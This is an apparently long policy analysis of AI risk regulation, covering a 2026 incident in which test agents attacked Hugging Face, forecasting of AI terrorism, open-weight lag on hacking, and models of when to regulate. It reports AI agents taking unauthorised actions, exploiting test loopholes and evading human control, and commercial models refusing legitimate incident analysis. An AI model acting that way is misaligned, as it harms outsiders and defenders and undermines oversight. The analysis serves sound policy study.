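This doesn't show how often agents will attack anyone in ordinary use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on releasing open-weight models, points out that OpenAI ran its tests with reduced safeguards, and that the accounts don't show that ordinary customer access caused the intrusion. To work out a rate, regulators also need developers to report the number of test runs along with the number of failures. Nineteen unauthorised actions in 100 runs would be alarming and would call for a different response from nineteen in a million.

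According to the same paper, Hugging Face's staff ran into an unexpected problem when they tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which triggered their safeguards. The staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. Safeguards that reduce misuse can therefore increase harm after an attack by slowing down the people trying to limit the damage.

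Nobody can yet predict whether the next generation of agents will behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. If training rewarded it, developers could look for the same reward in their next run. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and developers may have trained another model by then.

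### What the warnings had right

Earlier warnings had described this kind of failure quite well. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a paper on systems that secretly pursue goals their developers don't share, warned that unacceptable outcomes could occur before public release, including during training and evaluation. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed evading human control as one of four dangers. Five months before the attack, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were exploiting loopholes in tests.

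None of those warnings mentioned July 2026, Hugging Face or a group of 1,200 agents. One of the three investigators was surprised even though she studies such risks for a living. She titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and called the attack "a major warning shot".

Developers could have prevented most of this without knowing when a failure would happen or whom it would harm. Knowing what kind of failure to expect was enough reason to cut test machines off from the internet and watch for agents sending one another messages. Several US banks have since put similar limits on their own agents, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

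That is easier to see in hindsight, because the 2024 paper also described AI systems that manipulate politicians and take over swarms of armed drones. A company that guarded equally against every scenario in the literature would spend heavily on some that may never happen. Isolating a test was a good choice because it costs little and blocks many different failures, whichever comes first.

### An attack without a date

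In a 2026 study of terrorism, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center also separated what kind of event might happen from when it might happen. They conducted a "pre-mortem", in which planners imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. They imagined an AI-enabled terrorist attack that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds.

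Casper, one of the co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette that the form of an attack using AI and the kind of model used are both fairly easy to predict. The form is predictable because developers and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. The attackers will probably use an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one, because a developer that uses every available safeguard can make misuse very difficult. He gives no date, and his time range is too wide to schedule a law around. He thinks that something will happen eventually and that the risk is credible "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

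The form an attack would take is also disputed. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should weigh conventional attacks about as heavily as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Evidence from real groups supports this. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had used well-known AI models to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn to use drones as weapons. In November the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for attacks. According to the same article, terrorists' known uses of AI have not yet led to a mass-casualty attack.

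It was foreseeable that terrorists would adapt commercial drones. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* listed this threat in 2018, years before chatbots became popular. This general category of threat has proved more useful than the paper's vivid example, a fictional incident report about a cleaning robot that enters a ministry and attacks the finance minister.

Forecasters can also identify a plausible kind of harm but badly misjudge how often it will occur. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government feared that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, and it invaded Iraq partly for that reason. Over the next two decades, terrorists produced only crude versions of these weapons, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, which puts civilian deaths from the invasion and the war that followed at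 about 200,000. The article argues that AI and synthetic biology now make the fear more realistic. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

### Preparing without a rate

To run an ordinary cost-benefit analysis on terrorism, a government has to estimate the expected harm per year, which is

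attempts × chance of success × damage per success

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses this breakdown to assess how conflicts outside the great powers would affect catastrophic terrorism. Where AI helps with planning, it rates increases in attempts and in success as "likely or probable" and an increase in severity as a "realistic possibility". These ratings give the likely direction of change but not its size, since a 5% rise in attempts and a fivefold rise would both count as an increase.

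In a hypothetical example, a government knows three quantities to within a factor of ten: 1 to 10 attempts a year, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and 100 to 1,000 deaths if it does. Expected deaths then range from 1 to 1,000 a year. A measure that halves the chance of success would save an expected 0.5 to 500 lives a year. If the government values a life at $10 million, the measure is worth between $5 million and $5 billion a year.

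The extreme combinations are unlikely, but if the three errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of results still runs from about $23 million to $1.1 billion. That range is too wide to determine whether the measure is worth adopting at $200 million a year, though at $3 million it would be worth adopting anywhere in the range.

More trials like the one by Hong and colleagues could narrow the estimated chance of success, but even a perfect estimate would leave a hundredfold range. The number of attempts depends on people's motives, which nobody can test by experiment. Waiting for a record of real attacks would take too long. If attacks happened once every ten years on average, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none in the next five years, so five years without one would be weak evidence that the danger is low.

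For frequent harms such as fraud, a government can count cases and analyse them in the usual way within a year or two, if someone collects the data. It knows the categories of rare, severe harm well enough to start work now on isolated testing, staff who can investigate incidents, and hospitals that can cope with an outbreak or a network failure. Legislators will probably have to judge whether an expensive restriction to prevent these rare harms is worth its cost before anyone can measure how often they occur.

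## How fast abilities spread and how fast society adjusts

Hospitals need time to prepare for an attack, so any plan to protect them assumes a delay between a model first gaining a dangerous ability and many people feeling the effects. That assumption has held well in workplaces, where organisations change slowly, but it is much weaker for attacks because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company to use a new model. Anyone can download a model about as good at hacking as the best closed models were several months earlier.

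### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case for expecting society to have plenty of time to adjust. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan of the CSET study) and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades.

They start by separating four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require new laws or a different kind of firm. Fast invention therefore doesn't guarantee fast diffusion. For example, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 follow-up, reports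 that hardly anyone was using models that reason before answering nearly a year after companies first released them. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically.

The next premise is that safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

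Organisations adjust slowly to new technology even when safety isn't at stake. Electric motors made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from electricity only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the effects of AI will be gradual even if its abilities improve suddenly. Their argument is more convincing for hospitals than for software companies. Programmers can start using a new model the afternoon it is released, without the kind of rebuilding that factories needed to benefit from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people can have access to a product without having learned to work with it, so the relevant measure is how much they use it.

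### Counting users and counting hours

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for these figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20% within three. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and its owner may have used it for many more hours, so it isn't clear which technology spread faster.

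Those figures are from before companies had capable AI agents. If the share of working hours had doubled every year since, it would have reached between 2% and 14% by August 2026. At 2%, AI would still be a minor tool, while at 14% it would be involved in one working hour in seven. A government can't tell from the number of users which is closer to the truth. Surveys of whether firms use AI have the same problem, because they count a firm that drafts one press release with a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated its accounts department.

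The wider economy still looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepts their view of the labour market. He points to average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. But national averages can hide losses in small occupations, and according to the essay itself, copywriters and translators have lost a substantial number of jobs.

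Companies that build AI have adopted it much faster than the rest of the economy. At Anthropic, for example, AI already writes most of the new code. Economy-wide averages are therefore a poor guide to adoption in the sector where its speed matters most for future models.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. There are no records of cases similar to an AI catastrophe from which to calculate its probability, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, explains that they therefore consider estimated probabilities of catastrophe a poor basis for policy. They would rather governments fund research into risks that arise after release and monitor those risks closely.

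For risks that remain uncertain, they prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Measures such as a stronger free press or better-trained government technologists are useful under many forecasts. Drastic restrictions are useful mainly if superintelligent AI is coming and will be hard to control, and they think such restrictions would make things much worse if it isn't coming. But some of their resilience measures assume that AI will remain under human control, so those depend on a forecast too.

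They say governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new limits such as circuit breakers, which halt trading. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that their argument is also compatible with laws on harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes.

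In their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to readers who took "normal" to mean predictable, arguing that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his social ones were mostly in the wrong direction. Observers also expected AI to be used to manipulate elections more than it has been, and most did not foresee that chatbots would feed some users' delusions.

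This is a good argument against rules aimed at one imagined harm. It also weakens their own forecast a little, because "over decades" is a prediction about society too. They base that forecast on a few earlier technologies, none of which helped develop its own successor.

They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns what happens after invention. The main test of the thesis is therefore adoption data, which are poor. They acknowledge the shortage of good measurements and plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into a warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform a field.

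### A few users are enough

The main objection to relying on slow adoption is that serious misuse needs very few adopters. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later reply to Thompson, that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational change. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from an ability, and on how well society prepares.

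Kapoor and Narayanan's best example comes from computer security. Fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years been far better than people at finding some flaws. Anyone can download them, yet they became standard tools for defenders. The two admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

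Organisations that are slow to adopt AI are usually slow to adopt defences as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open releases, Papadatos, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but the same slowness leaves the hospital exposed to attack. In August 2026, researchers at the firm Dream found that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

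The thesis also overlooks benefits and risks that arise while companies develop AI, because it holds that they arise when people deploy it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and developers use new models for their own research before the public has access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't overcome outside limits by improving its own design. That is true of drug trials and planning permission, but an AI company faces fewer such limits, apart from its supply of chips, because much of its work is software. Faster research at AI companies would leave everyone else less time to prepare for each new model, even if no hospital had adopted the previous one.

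### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, agrees that governments can't keep a dangerous ability out of reach for good, but thinks they can use the delay before it spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls this delay an adaptation buffer. The buffer runs from when an ability first appears at the frontier to when it becomes widely available.

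The buffer ends because copying an ability gets cheaper, even while the best models get more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can track the most advanced models by watching a few giant clusters, but to keep one fixed ability away from everyone, it has to watch more and smaller developers every year.

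The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a reasonable measure of the buffer:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2025 | Overall performance | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Overall performance (ECI) | 4 months, or 8 points |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber ability | 6–10 months |
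| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

AISI tested open-weight and closed AI models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the network. A full attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models. No staff defended the simulated networks, so the results are better evidence of the lag between models than of how a real attack would go.

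Some evidence suggests that open models are further behind closed ones than they appear. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compared public with private tests, found that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, beat two leading closed models on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios, but Epoch AI's cyber index puts it more than six months behind.

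Limiting access to powerful closed models is still worthwhile if defenders use the several months before open-weight models catch up. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes too far in concluding that it no longer achieves much. The lag could change, however, and AISI warns that its figures don't show how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

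### What fits into four months

If an ability spreads g months after it first appears, and a defence takes T months to put in place, work on the defence has to start no later than g − T months after the ability first appears. If g − T is negative, work has to start before any model has the ability. The table sets g at four months. Its values for T are rough assumptions, except for electrical transformers, which data-centre developers now wait two to three years to get.

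| Defence | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Warn hospitals and utilities, and disconnect exposed systems | 1 month | 3 months after |
| Search common software for flaws with the new model, and send out fixes | 3 months | 1 month after |
| Plan and rehearse running a hospital without its network | 4 months | Same day |
| Separate a hospital group's critical systems from the rest of its network | 18 months | 14 months before |
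| Pass and enforce a law on screening orders for synthetic DNA | 24 months | 20 months before |
| Buy spare transformers for the power grid | 24–36 months | 20–32 months before |
| Develop an antiviral drug that works on many viruses | 10 years | Almost 10 years before |

Only the first three can wait for proof that the ability exists. A forecast helps with some of the others. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues gave 5 to 12 months' warning. Adding a four-month lag makes 9 to 16 months, which is still too short for the hospital group. With a seven-month lag, the group would have 12 to 19 months, which is just enough if the forecast came close to 12 months ahead.

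Fixing a flaw quickly can still leave users exposed, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. Firefox's developers publish the code of security fixes before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Finding flaws with a frontier model therefore protects people only if the fixes reach them before attackers can exploit the published code.

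Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and by delaying their release for a limited time. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. Z.ai had announced the model by mid-August, and Epoch AI was listing it as the top open-weight model by mid-October, so the delay probably added two months at most. Two extra months would be a large gain for the hospital plan in the table but would make almost no difference to the antiviral drug.

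Kapoor and Narayanan also accept short delays that give defenders time. They object to trying to make the delay permanent, because the government would have to control ever more models, and eventually research itself. They compare this with the US government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking. The government later abandoned those attempts. Like Toner, they think most of the effort should go into defences.

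Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. New software around an unchanged model sharply raised its score on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that this is a realistic worry.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to find defences to build during the buffer. They trace harm through five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy targets the first two steps, while adaptation takes them as given and targets the other three.

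One of their examples is spear phishing, the sending of deceptive emails tailored to the recipient. A criminal uses AI to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer (the use), gets into its confidential files (the initial harm) and sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses (the wider effect).

Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter criminals. Defence applies if the emails arrive anyway. The company can train staff to recognise them, install software that flags suspicious messages, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Remedy applies if the criminal gets in. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't be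 sure which to trust. Governments can also discourage engineers from working for the foreign state, which may need their experience to understand the files.

Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that each of these measures would work, but an example with invented numbers shows why it helps to act at all three points. Suppose phishing leads to 10 break-ins a year across an industry, each doing $5 million of damage, or $50 million in total. Avoidance cuts the number of emails by 30%, defence halves the share that succeed, and remedy reduces the damage from each success by 40%. Together they reduce the total to $10.5 million, although no single measure would cut it by more than half. If new models then let criminals send five times as many equally convincing emails, the damage rises to $52.5 million.

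Adaptation therefore has to be continuous. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to carry out a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and measuring the result. For smoking, this took decades after people widely understood the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that American institutions are weak, and these institutions have to pass budgets and coordinate many agencies before resilience can have much effect. Preferring resilience to restriction thus means relying partly on government competence.

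### Where slow adoption buys time

In workplaces and markets, a government usually has time to learn from events. If firms take ten years to reorganise around AI, officials can track hours of use, wages and job losses, try a retraining scheme, and change it several times before the largest effects arrive. Most mistakes can be repaired, although Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass unemployment could cause instability that is harder to undo than unemployment in its early stages. Consumer products need closer attention, because a person can start confiding in a chatbot without waiting for an employer's approval.

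Slow adoption does little to protect against an attack that needs only a few capable users. Suppose a hospital group waits for the first serious attack with an open-weight model before starting its 18-month rebuild. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that pace continues and open-weight models stay as many months behind the frontier as they are now, they will be able to complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long by the time the hospitals finish.

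## The case for acting in advance and the case for waiting

A hospital group that waits for its first serious attack may start rebuilding too late, but a government that regulated every imaginable danger would waste money and block useful products. People who want governments to wait assume that harm will become visible while there is still time to correct it, and people who want early rules assume that the rules will work. The first assumption was tested in 2026, when AI agents attacked outsiders. Investigators traced the attack within days and companies reacted within weeks, but in early December the United States still had no binding federal rule in response.

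### Why a government might wait

Regulators may know too little to write good rules. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article favouring regulation, quotes critics who would postpone rules on existential threats until "regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". One critic, McGinnis, sees an overwhelming case against such rules today because they would delay large and fairly certain benefits.

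This argument is right about technical details. A law written in 2023 around pre-training compute would have missed much of the progress that reinforcement learning brought a year later. The argument is weaker for kinds of danger, because regulators still worry about the same four that Anderljung and colleagues listed in 2023. Uncertainty therefore justifies leaving technical details out of a statute, but it is a poor reason not to pass one.

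Supporters of waiting also say that bad rules are hard to undo because, once companies have paid to comply and officials have built careers on enforcement, few people have a reason to push for repeal. So far, though, AI rules have been easy to undo. President Biden's executive order lasted 15 months. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Commission was proposing to loosen its digital rules in 2025. The changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

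Repealing a rule doesn't recover the products it kept people from developing. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell 35% after a possible extension of product liability. But supporters of waiting usually rely on liability, so their approach can discourage innovation too.

The most important premise is that harm will appear in time for someone to correct it. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard analysis of when governments can leave this to the courts. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, so liability can work before anyone is hurt. Liability has two advantages over regulation. The company usually knows more about its product than a regulator does, and the courts only have to act when something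 goes wrong. Liability fails when the company can't pay for all the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they can't tell who harmed them.

Suppose an AI company has $10 billion in assets and its model could cause a $100 billion disaster. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This would save society an expected $100 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected saving is only $10 million a year, and it won't buy the safeguard if it considers only its own losses. For smaller harms, such as those caused by a chatbot that misstates a refund policy, a court can make the company pay in full.

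### Why a government might act early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes it hard to decide when to act. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that this dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else.

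A harmful technology can be replaced after it is widely adopted, but this can take decades, and the technology can do a lot of harm in the meantime. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives some examples. Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but large numbers of drivers have only recently begun to switch. Governments replaced leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, partly because regulation encouraged research into substitutes.

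*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who points out that AI may be hard to control once it has been developed but is no harder to direct beforehand than other technologies. Scherer and Margot Kaminski also argue that regulating in advance can prevent harm, while a lawsuit may only compensate the victims.

Some harm can't be corrected. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why this matters even to a planner who isn't afraid of risk. In an invented example, a government can build a dam in a valley this year or next. Building now is worth 7, made up of 1 this year and 6 later. Next year the government will learn whether the untouched valley is worth 10 or nothing, which are equally likely. Preserving it for ever is therefore worth 5 on average. A government that waits can keep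 the valley if it is worth 10 and build for the later benefit of 6 if it isn't, which is worth 8 on average. Waiting is the best choice because it lets the government use what it learns, whereas building now rules out keeping the valley.

Both sides in the AI debate can use this reasoning. A supporter of waiting says that a government without a rule can always adopt one later. A supporter of early action says that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The argument for early action is stronger where the harm is permanent, because legislatures can repeal statutes, even if they find it difficult. Leaving a choice for later is useful only if the government will still be able to make it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, notes that such an option requires a credible right to act, limited losses in the meantime and a real decision at the end.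 A government without inspectors or legal access to models would struggle to regulate later, even if its constitution allowed it to.

That is also the argument for building institutions early. *Radical Optionality* holds that optimists and pessimists about AI should both want governments to build capacity now, because the stakes are high and the uncertainty is deep. The 29 European specialists whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed in mid-2024 agreed that whether rules last would depend more on enforcement than on technical details or scope. Few of them worked in industry, but enforcement seems to require trained staff regardless. The argument gives much less support to a ban or a licensing requirement, which needs some evidence that the restriction itself will help.

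### A simple comparison

Suppose acting early costs C, including any benefits that society gives up, and succeeds with probability e. Let p be the chance that a danger is real, w the chance that a real danger gives a timely warning, and H the harm if it doesn't. A government that waits pays C after a warning and suffers H without one. The expected cost of waiting is

W = p[wC + (1 − w)H]

A government that acts early pays C straight away. If the measure fails, the government is back in the waiting position, so its expected cost is C + (1 − e)W. Acting early is better when

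C < eW

With C = 1, H = 100 and p = 0.1, the result depends heavily on the chance of a warning:

| Chance of a timely warning (w) | Expected cost of waiting (W) | Act early if the chance of success (e) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.05 | 20% |
| 80% | 2.08 | 48% |
| 90% | 1.09 | 92% |
| 95% | 0.6 | Never |

At w = 80%, a measure that is sure to work is worth adopting early, but one with a 40% chance of success isn't, because 0.4 × 2.08 is only 0.83. At 95%, the government should wait even if the measure is certain to work. Two officials can therefore agree about how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how well the measure works, but still disagree about when to act because one expects more warning.

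Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a measure costs the same after a warning as before. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that late intervention can cost more. If the late measure cost five times as much, W at w = 80% would rise from 2.08 to 2.4, and a 42% chance of success would be enough to justify acting early. False alarms would also raise W. If a harmless technology had a 20% chance of setting off the same response, W would rise from 2.08 to 2.26.

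A failed early rule could also do damage beyond its cost. For instance, it might convince people that someone has dealt with the problem, making them less likely to notice a warning. This possibility favours waiting. The formula also needs values for p and w, which people facing deep uncertainty can't agree on.

The example's largest omission is that a government can pay for better warnings. Raising w from 80% to 95% cuts the expected cost of waiting by about 1.5, whereas a perfect early measure saves about 1.1 after subtracting its own cost. In this example, if incident reports and government evaluators could raise w that much for less than 0.4, they would be a better buy than the perfect measure.

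### What economic models assume about learning

The simple comparison takes the chance of a warning as given. Economists have built models in which society learns about a danger over time, and their advice depends mainly on where they think that knowledge comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability. If m is the initial chance that a disaster is coming and r the rate at which it would arrive, the chance after t quiet years is

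m × e^(−rt) / (1 − m + m × e^(−rt))

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming (m), and set its arrival rate at 5% a year (r), so that it would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A planner should therefore adopt the new technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it would do the least damage, and speed up as the chance of disaster falls.

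In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't go back. Optimal adoption takes about 40 years to complete if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The more promising technology calls for more caution because its potential damage also grows faster, and because so much of its benefit lies in the distant future that a few years' delay loses little of it.

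These dates are not advice on AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves ask for caution. The new technology in their model starts out no better than the old one and, in the slower case, is only 6% better after ten years, so society gives up little by waiting. If the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster improvement favours faster adoption, though the best path is still gradual. They also accept that quick adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

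Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this, but to get the order of adoption right, the regulator generally has to know which sectors could do the most harm. Without a separate tax for each sector, a regulator can temporarily keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors and let the others choose whether to adopt it. The EU's AI Act similarly imposes stricter duties on uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure.

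The most important assumption is that knowledge arrives with time, however few people use the technology. Gans, in his paper on adoption, assumes instead that society discovers harm only through use, and this can reverse the advice. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3. Adopting it fully in the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2 but shows whether it is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is safe and brings a further benefit of 1 in the second period. A planner who values the second period at 90% of the first would treat that chance as worth 0.54 today. Full adoption therefore comes out 0.34 ahead on average, as long as society can stop using a harmful technology.

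If the planner can't stop, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.38, and the planner shouldn't adopt at all. If the chance of harm were 30% instead of 40%, the best plan would be to adopt about 60% in the first period and then decide.

Most observers learned that chatbots could feed people's delusions only after many people had used the chatbots, whereas evaluators can measure a model's hacking ability before release. Governments would have learned little about the delusions from a long delay before release, but they could have used the time to prepare for the hacking.

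Gans's other paper, on the direction of innovation, concludes that liability after harm often works better than restrictions in advance. Liability makes companies consider possible harm while leaving them free to use a technology whose benefits outweigh that harm. However, his main model assumes that the harm is never larger than the output of the fully developed technology, which fits a faulty product much better than an epidemic.

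Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that people learn about both as time passes and as it is used. The regulator doesn't know what a company has learned or how much of the harm the company will bear. They prove that the regulator can guarantee the best result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as information arrives, and the company may always go more slowly. When a better-informed company holds back, it does so because bad news may be coming, and the rest of society benefits from its caution.

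The proof assumes a regulator that can measure the technology's scale and fully enforce the cap. It also assumes an agreed probability that the technology is dangerous. Under deep uncertainty there is no such agreement, and the problems with compute thresholds show how hard it is to find a good measure of scale.

A slowdown also has to produce something useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) studies proposals to both cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and limit how far development falls behind. Meeting both limits depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17.2 months even if all the company's compute went into safety research,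 and the limit on delay allows 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

These figures illustrate the logic and are not estimates of the real risk. They show that people who want a slowdown are also making a forecast, about what researchers will achieve with the extra time.

### How much evidence is enough

Almost everyone in this debate supports "evidence-based" policy, but they disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is missing. In *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called for governments to base AI policy on scientific evidence and to help produce more of it. The same year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for doing nothing, as it did with tobacco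 and fossil fuels. They argued that regulation should first help people find and study the risks.

Both positions would have governments require companies to disclose more. They differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof. A strict reading of "evidence-based" leaves a company free to release a model unless someone has shown that it is dangerous. Casper and his co-authors reply that the company often controls the access needed to show this.

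*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It counts historical cases, models, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. As an example, it says that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it could do extensive damage.

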